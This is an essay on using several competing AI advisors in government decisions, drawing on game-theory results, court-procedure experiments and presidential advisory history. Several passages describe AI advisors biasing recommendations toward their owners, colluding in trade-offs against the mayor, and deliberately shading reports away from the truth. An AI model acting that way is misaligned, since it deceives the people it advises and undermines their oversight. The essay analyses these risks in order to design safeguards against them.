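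The user chooses an action a, such as a drug to prescribe, and the result also depends on facts y that she doesn't know. Her utility u(a, y) is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how good the result is for her, and Uᵢ(a, y) does the same for advisor i. The condition is that there are weights w₁ to wₖ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action and every set of facts

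|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

Geometrically, the user's utility, apart from the constant, lies within ε of the "convex hull" of the advisors' utilities, which is the set of all their weighted averages. The constant doesn't matter because adding the same amount to every option's utility changes nobody's preferences. The weights must exist, but the user doesn't need to know them.

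The city's three advisors meet the condition with ε equal to zero for a mayor who weighs the values equally, because the average of their scores equals hers. They also meet it for any mayor who gives each value a weight of at least 0.1. A mayor who gave the environment no weight would fall outside the hull, because every advisor gives it some.

Collina and colleagues illustrate the condition with drug companies that offer AI advice to doctors. Each system gives weight to patients' recovery but also favours its own company's drug. In this invented example, every system adds 0.3 to the score of its own drug.

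| Drug | Benefit to patient | Company A's AI | Company B's AI | Company C's AI | Average of the AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Each AI prefers its own company's drug, so two of the three prefer the wrong one. But the average is exactly 0.1 above the patient's benefit for every drug, so the biases cancel and ε is zero. If company B offered no AI, the best mix of the other two would have an ε of 0.075.

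### Why competition can protect the user

In the model, each developer first fixes how its system will converse, as a company does when it releases an AI system. The user knows how the systems behave, questions each one privately and then acts. The developers' choices are an equilibrium if no developer could get a better result by changing only its own system.

The honest strategy is the strategy of a perfectly aligned advisor, and V is the user's expected utility with one such advisor. E_N denotes averages in the equilibrium, and E_H denotes averages after one advisor switches to the honest strategy. We assume for now that the user acts the same way whichever advisor switches. This is true if an honest advisor could tell her the best action, because she would take it no matter who told her. The proof then has four steps.

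1. No advisor gains by switching, so E_H[Uᵢ] ≤ E_N[Uᵢ] for every advisor i.
2. Multiplying each inequality by that advisor's weight and adding them up gives E_H[ΣwᵢUᵢ] ≤ E_N[ΣwᵢUᵢ].
3. The weighted sum is always within ε of u − c. The left side is therefore at least E_H[u] − c − ε, and the right side is at most E_N[u] − c + ε. Cancelling c leaves E_N[u] ≥ E_H[u] − 2ε.
4. After the switch, the user could ignore everyone except the honest advisor, so E_H[u] ≥ V. Therefore E_N[u] ≥ V − 2ε.

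Informally, anything that hurts the user by more than 2ε must also hurt at least one advisor, and that advisor would do better by being honest. In the drug example, the doctor does as well as with a perfectly aligned advisor. Without company B's AI, the guarantee allows a loss of up to 0.15. The patient loses only 0.1 by taking drug A instead of drug B, so the guarantee no longer rules out that mistake.

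A second version of the theorem covers users who learn only roughly how good each action is. The user reports her beliefs honestly and is more likely to choose better actions, but doesn't always pick the best one. Her behaviour may then depend slightly on which advisor switched. If the difference is at most δ, the sum in step 2 can change by up to δ, and the guarantee becomes V − 2ε − δ.

In a third version, the user tests all the systems and then relies only on the one that serves her best. She again gets at least V − 2ε, and this holds without the assumption about who switches because she listens to only one system. A city that had several systems compete for a single contract, and tried them all before signing, would be in this position.

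None of these versions guarantees more than V. A perfectly aligned advisor would do at least as well as several competing advisors, so the theorem supports using several only when the single advisor available isn't well aligned with the mayor.

### Does a good mix exist in practice?

Collina and colleagues tested the condition on three datasets. For ETHICS, a collection of moral scenarios, they had GPT-4.1 mini play an ordinary person and rate 1,000 actions from wrong to right. They then created 100 imperfect advisors, each with a different wording of those instructions. For MovieLens, a set of film ratings, the target was the average rating real people gave each film, and they again used 100 differently worded prompts to create the advisors.

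The best weighted average of the 100 advisors had about 52% less squared error than the best single advisor on ETHICS and about 71% less on MovieLens. When the weights didn't have to add up to 1, the reductions were 52% and 75%. The results were similar when the advisors started from six distinct outlooks, such as those of a utilitarian, a legal analyst and a social justice advocate, or those of fans of six film genres.

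The simple average performed poorly, and on MovieLens it was worse than the best single advisor. So an AI council that averaged its members' scores could miss a good mix even when one exists. Under the theorem, competition is supposed to protect the user without anyone finding the right weights for that mix.

OpinionQA contains Americans' answers to Pew Research Center surveys and the answers of nine language models to the same questions. The researchers randomly chose 50 people from each survey and tried to reproduce each person's answers by mixing the models' answers. The best mix with non-negative weights consistently beat the best single model, and the error generally fell as they added models.

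These results make the condition more plausible, but they don't measure the theorem's ε, which is the largest gap between the mix and the user's utility. The experiments measured average squared error, which can be small even if the mix is badly wrong about a few important cases. However, Collina and colleagues show that the condition needs to hold only for outcomes that can occur in equilibrium or under the honest strategy. In the ETHICS test, the "person" was also a language model, and the advisors were mostly the same model with reworded instructions, so a close match was easier to find.

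The researchers also simulated the version in which the user picks one advisor, using two invented games and one based on film ratings, with up to six advisors. Each advisor began with the strategy that suited it best. The advisors she hadn't chosen then took turns offering her something better for both her and themselves, until none could. Her utility never fell below the theoretical minimum, though it sometimes matched it. In about a quarter of the film groups, she ended up better off than in the worst possible equilibrium. Adding a second advisor improved her results substantially in most cases, so a government might get much of the benefit from a single well-chosen rival.

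### Shared bias and collusion

Competition can't remove a bias that every advisor shares. Suppose the company that built all three of the city's advisors owns part of the rail operator, and each advisor adds two points to the rail link's total. The link's average rises from 5.33 to 7.33, above the housing's 5.67. Every weighted average of the advisors' totals for the link includes the same two points. With equal weights, ε is one point, so the guarantee allows a loss of two points, which is more than the 0.67 difference between the mayor's best and worst projects.

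Collina and colleagues suggest that a good mix could also arise by accident, if many developers tried to match the user's values and missed in random directions. By their formula, 415 advisors are enough for a 95% chance of this when there are ten actions, ten possible sets of facts and an ε of 0.1. Fewer may be enough, but the formula assumes that the developers' errors are independent, which seems unlikely because language models often make the same mistakes.

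The theorem does not cover factual errors that all the advisors share, because the model assumes that everyone starts with the same correct probabilities. If all the advisors rely on an inflated passenger forecast, a perfectly aligned advisor would rely on it too, so matching that advisor does not protect against the error.

The proof also assumes that each advisor decides for itself. Suppose the three drug companies agreed to recommend drug A to everyone. Company A's score would rise from 0.6 to 0.8, but company B's would fall from 0.9 to 0.5, and company C's from 0.6 to 0.5. B and C would do better by being honest, so the agreement would hold only if something outside the model gave them a reason to keep it, such as a payment or the threat of retaliation in another market.

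Advisors that work together for years have more opportunities of this kind. The prosperity advisor might overlook a park's faults this year if the environment advisor overlooks a rail link's faults next year. Such deals would be harder to make if each advisor spoke with the mayor separately, as in the model, and easier if the advisors deliberated in private as an AI council.

### Private facts, unaware rivals and confused users

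All the advisors in the model see the same facts. If only the rail operator's system has the passenger counts, no rival can reveal them, and it matters a great deal which advisor switches to honesty. In the second version of the theorem, δ could then be so large that the guarantee is useless. Giving every advisor the same files would help the mayor more than adding another advisor without access to them.

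Advisors must also take their rivals into account. Collina and colleagues show this with a judge who thinks a defendant is two-thirds likely to be guilty. A right verdict is worth 2 to the judge and a wrong one 1. The prosecutor gains only from convictions and the defender only from acquittals, but both care somewhat about the truth, and their utilities add up to the judge's. Each advisor knows the facts but believes the judge hears nobody else.

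The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defender's best plan is to report every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones as innocent. A report of innocence is then right half the time, and the judge, who acquits when in doubt, always follows it. One in three defendants is guilty but goes free, so the judge's average result is 5/3 instead of 2. If the lawyers knew about each other, they would have to reach an equilibrium, and the theorem would guarantee the full 2.

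Writing three value profiles for three systems doesn't create this kind of competition. If the developers designed or trained each system separately, it may behave like the unaware lawyers. The mayor would then depend on the systems' honesty and could not count on rivalry to produce it.

The theorem also assumes that the user knows how each advisor behaves and draws the correct conclusions from what it tells her. An advisor gains nothing by becoming honest if she can't tell the difference, or if she prefers whichever report is best written. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are highly stylised and that equilibria are hard to compute even in simpler games. They also model a user with a single set of values, which a divided cabinet doesn't have.

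### Advisors who expect a second opinion

An advisor that wants the mayor to reach the right answer may still have a reason to give her a wrong one. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, study an advisor who knows that the decision-maker may also ask a personal AI assistant and can predict its answer. The decision-maker takes a weighted average of the advice she receives and her own estimate. Unlike the listeners in the cheap-talk models, she doesn't try to work out why anyone said what they did.

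Let r be the answer the advisor wants her to reach, m her own estimate and s the assistant's answer. Let p be the probability that she consults the assistant. The advisor's weight relative to her own estimate is q, and the assistant's weight relative to those two combined is t. The advisor's best recommendation is

r + (r − m)/q + Δ(r − s), where Δ = (1 + 1/q) × pt / ((1 − p)(1 + t)² + p)

The second term corrects for her own estimate. The third pushes the advice away from the assistant's answer, and Δ determines how hard.

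Suppose the rail link will attract 50,000 passengers a day, and the mayor's own estimate is also 50,000, but her assistant will predict 60,000. She gives the advisor as much weight as her own estimate, and the assistant as much as both together, so q and t are both 1. If there is a 50% chance that she will ask the assistant, Δ is 0.4 and the advisor reports 46,000. Her final estimate is then 48,000 if she doesn't ask and 54,000 if she does, compared with 50,000 and 55,000 if the advice were honest. Shading the advice reduces her average squared error by a fifth, but it makes her estimate worse whenever she doesn't ask the assistant.

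If the decision-maker is certain to ask the assistant for a second opinion, the advisor reports 30,000 and her final estimate is exactly right. But anyone who reads only the advisor's report, such as a journalist or a court, will be badly misled. The advisor shades its report more as a second opinion becomes more likely. The shading is greatest when she trusts the assistant moderately, because the advisor has little to correct if she hardly trusts the assistant and little influence if she trusts it almost completely.

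A group of advisors is especially prone to this problem because each knows that the mayor will hear from the others. She could collect their reports before any advisor sees the others, but that won't help much if an advisor can predict a rival's answer by asking the same commercial model the same question. Requiring advisors to show their data and calculations would make shading easier to detect.

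Liu and Sinchaisri also ran an online game in which 69 people acted as city managers and forecast quantities such as the number of applications for a municipal grant. The researchers prepared numbers in advance and labelled them as advice from a city AI system or a personal AI. When both appeared automatically, participants on average gave a weight of 0.35 to their own initial forecast, 0.37 to the city system's advice and 0.28 to the personal AI's. In other rounds, participants had to type a code to see the personal AI's advice. They did so 51% of the time when the code had four characters and 25% of the time when it had ten, so an advisor often can't be sure whether a second opinion will influence the decision.

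In one part of the game, the researchers sometimes shaded the city system's advice so that it missed the truth by as much as the personal AI's advice, but in the opposite direction. The average error was 24.9 with shaded advice and 30.3 with ordinary advice. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 15.4 points better to 4.5 points worse, so shading may not have helped. A participant who averaged the two recommendations would have had no error with the shaded advice. Most of that benefit disappeared because participants also relied on their own forecasts and didn't trust the two sources equally. An advisor that shades its advice has to estimate those weights, and a bad estimate may leave the participant further from the truth than honest advice would have.

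## Do courts find the truth better with opposing advocates or a neutral investigator?

Courts have long used both rival advocates and neutral investigators. In an adversarial procedure, typical of England and the United States, each party gathers and presents the case for its own side. In an inquisitorial procedure, more typical of continental Europe, a neutral official gathers the evidence for all sides. A mayor with several advisors who hold different values is roughly in the position of an American jury, while a mayor with one impartial advisor depends on something like a continental judge.

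Researchers can't easily count how often each kind of court gets the facts wrong, because they would have to know what really happened in each case. In *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (1975), Damaska considers this a formidable problem. Most of the evidence therefore comes from experiments with invented disputes.

### How the two procedures divide the work

Damaska gives the example of a driver on trial for manslaughter. Under an inquisitorial procedure, the judge starts with a file that summarises what the witnesses know. The witnesses serve the court rather than either side, and a lawyer who coaches one comes close to committing a crime. Each witness tells the story in their own words and answers the judge's questions, and the lawyers may then ask a few more.

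Under an adversarial procedure, each side calls its own witnesses, often after going over their testimony with them in the lawyer's office, and the other side cross-examines them. The judge or jury mostly listens. A judge who wanted to ask more would find it hard, because judges come to the trial knowing nothing about the case.

Real courts mix the two approaches. In *Book Review*, a 1977 assessment of the early experiments, Diamond and Zeisel point out that prosecution and defence lawyers also oppose each other in continental Europe, and suggest most of the evidence. Some American judges keep firm control of their trials. Diamond and Zeisel call the practical differences moderate.

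### How hard do advocates search?

Defenders of the adversarial system often claim that opposed lawyers dig up more facts. Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, tested this with 104 first-year law students, who played lawyers in an invented case. A man had knocked his friend to the floor of a tavern, and the friend had stabbed him with a piece of glass. The court had to decide whether the stabbing was self-defence.

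The students had five chances to buy facts about the case. Each fact required more points than the last, and the students believed that their pay depended partly on the points they had left. They then chose which facts to pass on to the judge. Half were partisans, who also earned more if their client won. The rest were neutral and were told to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. The researchers controlled whether 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts a student found favoured their side.

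Partisan lawyers searched harder than neutral ones only when most of the facts were against them. With 25% of the facts in their favour, partisans bought an average of 24.5 facts when facing a neutral lawyer and 27.5 when facing another partisan, while neutral lawyers bought 19.0 and 21.5 respectively. When at least half of the facts were favourable, the two groups did not differ reliably.

The judge would have received about the same number of different facts, between 18 and 21, under every arrangement. But the mix changed, because partisans passed on almost nothing that hurt their client. The table shows the percentages of facts for and against client A, first among those the students found and then among those they presented. In the last row, the figures for two neutral lawyers and for two partisans repeat the row above with "for" and "against" swapped.

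| Facts found | Two neutral lawyers | A's partisan and a neutral lawyer | A partisan for each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 50–50 | 60–40 | 50–50 |
| 25–75 | 25–75 | 33–67 | 36–64 |
| 75–25 | 75–25 | 88–12 | 64–36 |

Two partisans made a lopsided case look closer than it was. Lind and colleagues see some value in this, because the first facts found may be unrepresentative and the weaker side's extra searching helps correct for that, whereas neutral lawyers pass the unrepresentative facts on to the judge. But if the first facts were representative, the extra searching gives the judge a distorted picture. A mayor who hears almost as much against the rail link as for it can't conclude that the evidence is almost balanced.

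Pairing one partisan lawyer with one neutral lawyer always favoured the partisan's client, by 8 to 13 percentage points. A government could easily create this pairing by accident, for example by installing an impartial advisor and then letting the transport ministry bring its own AI system. It would do better to give the other side an advocate too, or to allow no advocates.

Diamond and Zeisel doubt that real lawyers would search as the students did. Each student had only one case, but an overworked public defender with a weak case may spend their time on a stronger one instead. An AI advisor that must divide a fixed amount of computing among many decisions could likewise learn to put less effort into those where its case is weak.

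### Who uncovers a hidden fact?

The students could buy any fact, but in real disputes one party often knows something damaging and wants to hide it. Block, Parker, Vyborna and Dusek studied this situation in an experiment published in 2000. A referee had to decide between two parties, only one of whom deserved to win. In the adversarial version, the parties developed and presented all the facts while the referee stayed passive. In the inquisitorial version, the referee ran the inquiry and the parties were only witnesses.

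When only the party that deserved to lose knew the damaging fact, the inquisitorial version revealed more and led to more accurate decisions. The adversarial version did better when the opponent had a clue about the fact, probably because the opponent then knew what to ask and otherwise had no advantage over the referee.

Block and Parker later looked at the cases in which the decisive fact was never revealed. Inquisitorial referees were still more accurate, and adversarial referees were more likely to split the disputed amount equally.

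Suppose the rail operator has an unpublished survey that predicts few passengers. If nobody else suspects it exists, the mayor needs an official who can demand the operator's files. But if the environment advisor has found a reference to the survey in an old contract, that advisor may ask better questions than the official would. The city could let rival advisors suggest questions and give a neutral official the power to demand answers.

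Theoretical work doesn't settle the question either. Dewatripont and Tirole argued that advocates are cheaper to motivate, but that is only one consideration. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, compare better-informed parties with a neutral investigator. In their model, the investigator averages the evidence, while an adversarial court compares the most favourable evidence from each side. Suppose five surveys predict 30,000, 40,000, 41,000, 42,000 and 90,000 passengers a day. The investigator reports the average, 48,600. If two advocates each show the mayor only their best survey and she takes the midpoint, she gets 60,000. But advocates may find surveys that the investigator would miss, and Kobayashi and Froeb conclude that neither system is always better.

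### Which procedure seems fair?

The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker collected their experiments in *Procedural Justice* (1975), which Diamond and Zeisel reviewed. In one experiment, they accused participants of illegal business espionage and tried them under either an adversarial or an inquisitorial procedure. Some participants believed they were guilty, some believed they were innocent and some didn't know. Participants and observers both favoured the adversarial trial. In another experiment, students in the United States, England, France and Germany also preferred it, although France and Germany use inquisitorial procedures.

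Thibaut and Walker then tried to find out what people liked about the adversarial procedure. Participants were more satisfied when there were two lawyers instead of one, when their lawyer was on their side, and when they had chosen the lawyer themselves. Among observers, only the number of lawyers made a difference. Most residents are observers of a city's decisions, so they might care more about hearing two advisors than about who picked them.

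To create prejudice, another experiment in the book had some participants first read about similar cases in which the conduct was mostly unlawful. Everyone then heard 50 facts about a new case, half suggesting that the conduct was lawful and half that it wasn't. The earlier cases influenced the verdict more when one person presented all the facts than when two opposed presenters each gave half. Diamond and Zeisel suggest that people discount what an advocate tells them but listen less critically to somebody they believe is balanced. A mayor may also listen less critically to an impartial advisor, especially if its report fits what she already thinks. The side that spoke last also had more influence, so a city with several advisors should vary the order of their reports.

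Diamond and Zeisel have two main objections to the book's conclusions. The participants were mostly students, who may not react like other citizens, and some of the inquisitorial trials were parodies. In some, the judge got all the information by questioning the parties and stopped after deciding that the facts were complete. The adversarial version's better results are therefore weak evidence about real courts, and the best procedure may lie somewhere between the two.

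*The Truth-Justice Tradeoff* (Sevier, 2014) found that litigants' views of how much truth and justice the adversarial system delivers depend heavily on who won, while their views of the inquisitorial system do not. This is a point in favour of a neutral investigator in government, because most government decisions disappoint somebody.

### One procedure for facts and another for values?

In 1978 Thibaut and Walker proposed matching the procedure to the dispute. They thought neutral officials should settle purely scientific questions, and adversarial trials should settle legal cases, which they regarded as conflicts of interest. Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, tested the public's views on this. People thought a murder case with an unknown killer was mainly about truth, but that justice mattered more in cases that depend on a comparison, such as whether a driver was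 as careful as a reasonable person would have been. They associated inquisitorial procedures with accuracy and adversarial ones with fair treatment, and were more willing to accept a court's decision when its procedure suited the dispute.

These experiments measured acceptance, not accuracy. Still, they suggest that the city could sensibly have a neutral investigator forecast how many passengers the rail link would carry, and have rival advocates argue about whether those journeys are worth the damage to the wetland.

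Starting in the 1960s, Arthur Kantrowitz and others proposed a similar institution for the United States, a "science court" that would settle the scientific questions behind public policy without political interference. President Ford's administration set up a task force, which held a public hearing in the autumn of 1976. Sevier recounts that critics at the hearing doubted anyone could separate scientific facts from moral questions, and objected that final rulings on science go against the scientific method. The idea faded after Ford left office. A neutral AI forecaster would face the same criticisms, though it could lessen the second by revising its forecasts whenever new evidence appeared.

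### What partisanship does to experts

In adversarial systems, the parties usually hire the expert witnesses. Murrie and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, tested whether this changes what the experts conclude. They offered psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two standard tests of sex offenders. A few weeks later, 108 of them returned to score case files for $400. Before they started, a man posing as a lawyer on the case talked to them for about 15 minutes. He told some that he worked for the prosecution and others that he worked for the defence. There was no such case, and both groups scored the same files.

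According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution scored the offenders about three points higher on one of the tests, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, than defence experts did. When the researchers compared every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher in 29% of the pairs. Ordinary error would produce such a gap in fewer than 3%. Across both tests, the largest difference between the groups was 0.85 standard deviations. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* notes that the bias was smaller on the Static-99, which leaves less to the expert's judgement.

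Experience didn't protect the experts from the bias, and most didn't recognise it in themselves. When asked who was most vulnerable, older experts named younger ones and public employees named private practitioners.

The real gap may be larger, because Murrie and colleagues assigned the experts to sides at random, while lawyers can look for experts who already agree with them. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* raises this possibility and explains that field studies can't show why experts favour the side that hired them. Ministers could also look for AI systems that already agree with them.

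A more mechanical test doesn't fully solve the problem, because experts can still choose how to present the result. Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues surveyed 109 experts for *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases* and found that those who usually worked for the defence were more likely to report scores in ways that suggested the lowest possible risk. Spamann (2020) found in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* that lawyers' roles also bias them quickly, and that an attempt to remove the bias failed.

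AI systems don't need fees or feel loyal to a team, but they may have a similar bias, since the models in the Swedish study readily took whichever side the prompt favoured. That study concerned writing tasks, not forecasts, so the city should test its own advisors by repeating Murrie's experiment. It could give one model the same files many times, tell it in half the runs that it works for the transport ministry and in the other half for the environment ministry, and compare the passenger forecasts. This would cost far less than Murrie's experiment with 108 psychologists. If the forecasts differed between the two halves, the city could get them from a separate system that isn't told which advisor will use them.

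### Court-appointed and joint experts

Asking biased experts to think more carefully doesn't seem to help much. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026), 159 German psychologists and psychology students judged whether a child's account of sexual abuse was credible. Some worked for the defence, some for the victim's side and some for the court. Half used a method from intelligence analysis, listing the possible explanations in a table and checking each piece of evidence against all of them.

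Experts for the defence stressed evidence against the child's account more than experts for the victim did, and the table made no significant difference. But all three groups rated the account as about equally credible, so the bias in their selection of evidence did not carry over to their conclusions. In one earlier study of this kind, letters from the two sides biased the experts, and telling them to consider both sides didn't correct it, but similar letters produced no bias in another earlier study.

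Courts can also appoint the expert themselves, which removes the expert's loyalty to one side. Continental courts commonly do this, and American federal judges are allowed to. But the expert's mistakes may then go unchallenged. In the experiment with the law students, neutral lawyers faithfully passed on whatever evidence they had found, even though it might have been unrepresentative. In the prejudice experiment, the single presenter did less to counteract the listeners' first impressions. A neutral forecaster for the city would therefore be safer if the advisors could see its data and question its methods.

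Courts can also have the two sides' experts testify together. In some versions, the experts first write a joint statement of what they agree and disagree about, then answer questions from the judge and each other. Kovera, in *Expert Evidence*, describes three studies of whether joint testimony reduces experts' bias, helps jurors decide and changes which experts lawyers hire, but reports no results. AI advisors could easily write a similar joint statement. If they had to list every number on which their forecasts differ, the mayor could see where a new survey might settle the argument.

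### What AI advocates would need

The adversarial system works best when both sides have similar money, skill and access to evidence, but they often don't. In *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, Demougin and Deffains present a model in which adversarial trials achieve any given level of justice at a lower social cost. Inquisitorial trials may still be better, because the state controls all the spending on investigation. In adversarial trials, that spending depends mainly on what each person can afford, which can produce large inequalities.

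A government could largely avoid this problem with AI by giving each advisor a copy of the same model, the same files and the same computing time, which no court can do with lawyers. But this doesn't guarantee equal evidence. If consultants have written ten reports on the railway and nobody has studied the wetland, a field survey would help the environment advisor more than computing time would. Identical copies also tend to miss the same mistakes, so they would probably be worse at cross-examining each other than two lawyers with different knowledge.

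Courts also restrain their advocates. Witnesses who lie risk prosecution, lawyers must not knowingly present false evidence, and judges can exclude unreliable material. Fluet and Lanzi's *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* models two opposed parties and shows that letting one attack the other for withholding information makes judgments worse unless there are suitable safeguards. An AI advisor could likewise learn that accusing its rivals of hiding something works even when they are not.

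A city can't threaten a language model with prison, but it can inspect the model's work more closely than a court can inspect a lawyer's. The city could record every document each advisor opened, including those the advisor left out of its report. The record would show whether the prosperity advisor had read a pessimistic survey and not mentioned it. It wouldn't reveal a survey the rail operator never handed over, so the city would still need the legal power to demand documents.

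The neutral judge is the hardest part of a court to reproduce. A judge with a stake in a case has to step aside, but a mayor who promised voters a railway still has to decide whether to build it. That is reasonable for questions of value, because voters chose her partly for her values. Since it is less reasonable for predicting passenger numbers, an independent body such as a statistics office could rule on disputed forecasts before she decides how much weight to give each consideration.

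## What happened when governments set human advisors against each other?

American presidents have always had advisors who disagree, usually because each runs a department with its own interests. The political scientist Alexander George wanted presidents to use these disagreements instead of suppressing them. In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), he says the president should ensure that every serious option has an advocate, make up for differences in the advocates' resources, and correct faults in the process before they damage the decision.

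George's list of resources includes staff, information, access to the president, allies in Congress and the press, and responsibility for carrying out the policy, which matters because officials listen to whoever will have to do the work. Copies of one AI model argue equally well, but they could still have unequal access, allies and responsibilities. For example, if the transport ministry's advisor also managed the city's building contracts, its opinion of the rail link would probably count for more.

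Multiple advocacy works only if the advisors really differ, none is much weaker than the rest, the president takes part, and there is time to argue. A "custodian" looks after the process, for instance by bringing in an outsider when an option has no defender. George gave this job to the president's national security advisor, who should not also recommend policies, defend them in public, carry them out or guard the president's political power.

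### Two decisions about Vietnam

In 1954, Vietnamese forces besieged a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu. Admiral Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, proposed American air strikes, while General Ridgway, the head of the army, strongly opposed intervention. President Eisenhower believed in having officials with different views debate in front of him, and he decided not to intervene. *Presidential Decision Making* (Pfiffner, 2005) contrasts this with President Johnson's decision to escalate the Vietnam War in 1965. The CIA director noted that Johnson wanted "no more divisions of opinion, no more bickering".

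Johnson did hear some dissent. George Ball, a senior State Department official, argued against escalation as a devil's advocate, someone assigned to oppose the group's preferred plan. But a devil's advocate's objections can become routine and have little effect, and Alexander George cites a former official's account of how this happened over Vietnam. After Vice-President Humphrey argued against bombing North Vietnam, the White House reportedly shut him out of its inner discussions for months.

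The comparison is suggestive, but the two presidents faced different situations, and a good debate doesn't prove the decision was right. George says nobody in the 1954 debate had an adequate analysis to support their position. Ridgway was preparing a detailed study, but he seems to have submitted it after Eisenhower had decided. George also admits that his evidence comes from a special class of foreign policy decisions, so it may not apply to a city's building plans.

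A decision about biological weapons shows more clearly what a formal process can add. Only the army really wanted these weapons, but the question had never reached the president because neither the secretary of defense nor the secretary of state would accept the political damage of recommending a change. President Nixon's system of ordering studies from the departments helped bring it to him, and he renounced the weapons. An AI advisor has no career to protect, so it could raise such questions more easily if its owners let it.

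### Can the custodian stay neutral?

In *Comment*, a reply in the same journal, Destler (1972) objected that George defined the custodian's role carefully but said little about where the custodian would get the power to perform it. Robert Cutler, who served Eisenhower and was George's example of a well-defined custodian, seems to have had far less influence than the job required. Destler also quotes President Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen, who observed that choosing between pieces of advice means choosing between advisers. A president hesitates to overrule a cabinet member whose prestige is at stake.

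A mayor can overrule an AI advisor without humiliating it. But the custodian of several AI advisors might have too much power rather than too little, because whoever writes their profiles and decides which files they see could determine the outcome of their debate in advance.

In a 1988 thesis, *The multiple advocacy strategy and the role of the custodian*, Moens tested George's ideas on four decisions from President Carter's first two years, about nuclear arms cuts, war in the Horn of Africa, relations with China and the fall of the Shah of Iran. Moens found the basic principles sound. But the system didn't produce several options when the advisors largely agreed. In those cases, the custodian could improve the debate by joining it, which George had advised against.

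The system broke down when the custodian stopped making sure that information flowed freely and all the advisors could take part. *Foreign Policy Under Carter* (Moens, 1990) describes how Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, changed from a broker into an advocate. A custodian may therefore be able to voice an opinion safely, but not while controlling what the president and the other advisors hear.

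Other critics doubt that every leader can use multiple advocacy. In *Building Effective Advisory System*, Mitchell argues that presidents choose arrangements that suit how they process information and deal with conflict, so multiple advocacy may not suit a particular president. Mintz and Wayne, in *The Polythink Syndrome and Elite Group Decision-Making*, use "polythink" for groups whose members see a problem in so many different ways that the result is conflict, confusion and leaks. Three decades after his original article, George revisited the subject with Eric Stern in *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (2002). They concluded that practices associated with multiple advocacy had helped uncover avoidable errors, but that governments had applied it too unevenly for it to be easily evaluated.

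### The Team B exercise

In 1976 the American government had outsiders compete with its own intelligence analysts. Each year the intelligence agencies jointly wrote an estimate of the Soviet Union's long-range nuclear forces. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, thought these estimates understated Soviet progress.

The board had some reason to think so. Garthoff reports in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that the agencies predicted in 1966 that the Soviet Union would have 800 to 1,200 intercontinental missile launchers by 1976, but the actual number was 1,601. The agencies had earlier overestimated, though. In 1957 they predicted up to 500 deployed missiles by the middle of 1961, when the Soviet Union actually had four.

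William Colby, the director of central intelligence, resisted the board's first proposal for a competition in 1975. His successor, George Bush, agreed to one the following year. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) describes three B Teams, which examined the same data as the agencies. Two dealt with technical questions and one with Soviet objectives.

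The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, is the one people usually mean by "Team B". CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) lists Paul Wolfowitz and two generals among those present, with a third general arriving later. The team's task was that of an advocate rather than a neutral reviewer. Extracts from its report in NIPP's *From the Archives* (2025) describe the task as determining whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet objectives were more ambitious than the official estimates suggested.

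Team B concluded that the Soviet Union intended to surpass the United States and was building forces to fight, survive and win a nuclear war. The official estimate said the Soviets were striving for forces that would leave them better off than the Americans if war came, but it did not say whether this was realistic. The agencies disagreed about that. According to Garthoff, the State Department's analysts doubted that Soviet leaders considered it a practical goal, while the military services thought they did. So the official side already contained several views, although the exercise cast it as the side that played down the threat.

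### Why the contest went badly

The technical teams and the agencies learned from each other, but the debate about objectives produced much less. The Senate committee's explanation is close to a list of George's conditions for success that were not met. Pipes's team represented only one segment of expert opinion, so the outcome was predetermined. The agencies sent relatively junior specialists to argue with prestigious and articulate opponents. The team was supervised fairly loosely and spent much of its effort attacking old estimates instead of producing alternatives to the new one. Somebody also leaked details to the press.

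Three senators added their own views. Gary Hart called the competition a cover for political pressure and said it had intimidated people with more balanced opinions. Daniel Patrick Moynihan replied that a team meant to challenge the official view would naturally disagree with it. He said a similar exercise in 1962 might have used people who had doubted the "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead in missiles. Malcolm Wallop complained that the agencies had long confined dissent to footnotes, and that the committee could not judge the quality of the two sides' arguments without asking which side was right.

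Moynihan was right that a challenger may be one-sided. The problem was that nobody had the job of arguing that the estimates were too alarming. The arrangement resembled one in the experiment with law students, where pairing a partisan with a neutral lawyer always favoured the partisan's client. A city that commissions an AI system to argue that its passenger forecast is too low should commission another to argue that the forecast is too high.

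### What later evidence showed

Many of Team B's fears proved exaggerated. Team B expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, more than twice the actual number. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, doubts that Soviet missiles gave Moscow a usable advantage even in theory. The outcome of a first strike on American missiles would have been highly uncertain, and the United States would still have had formidable forces to retaliate with.

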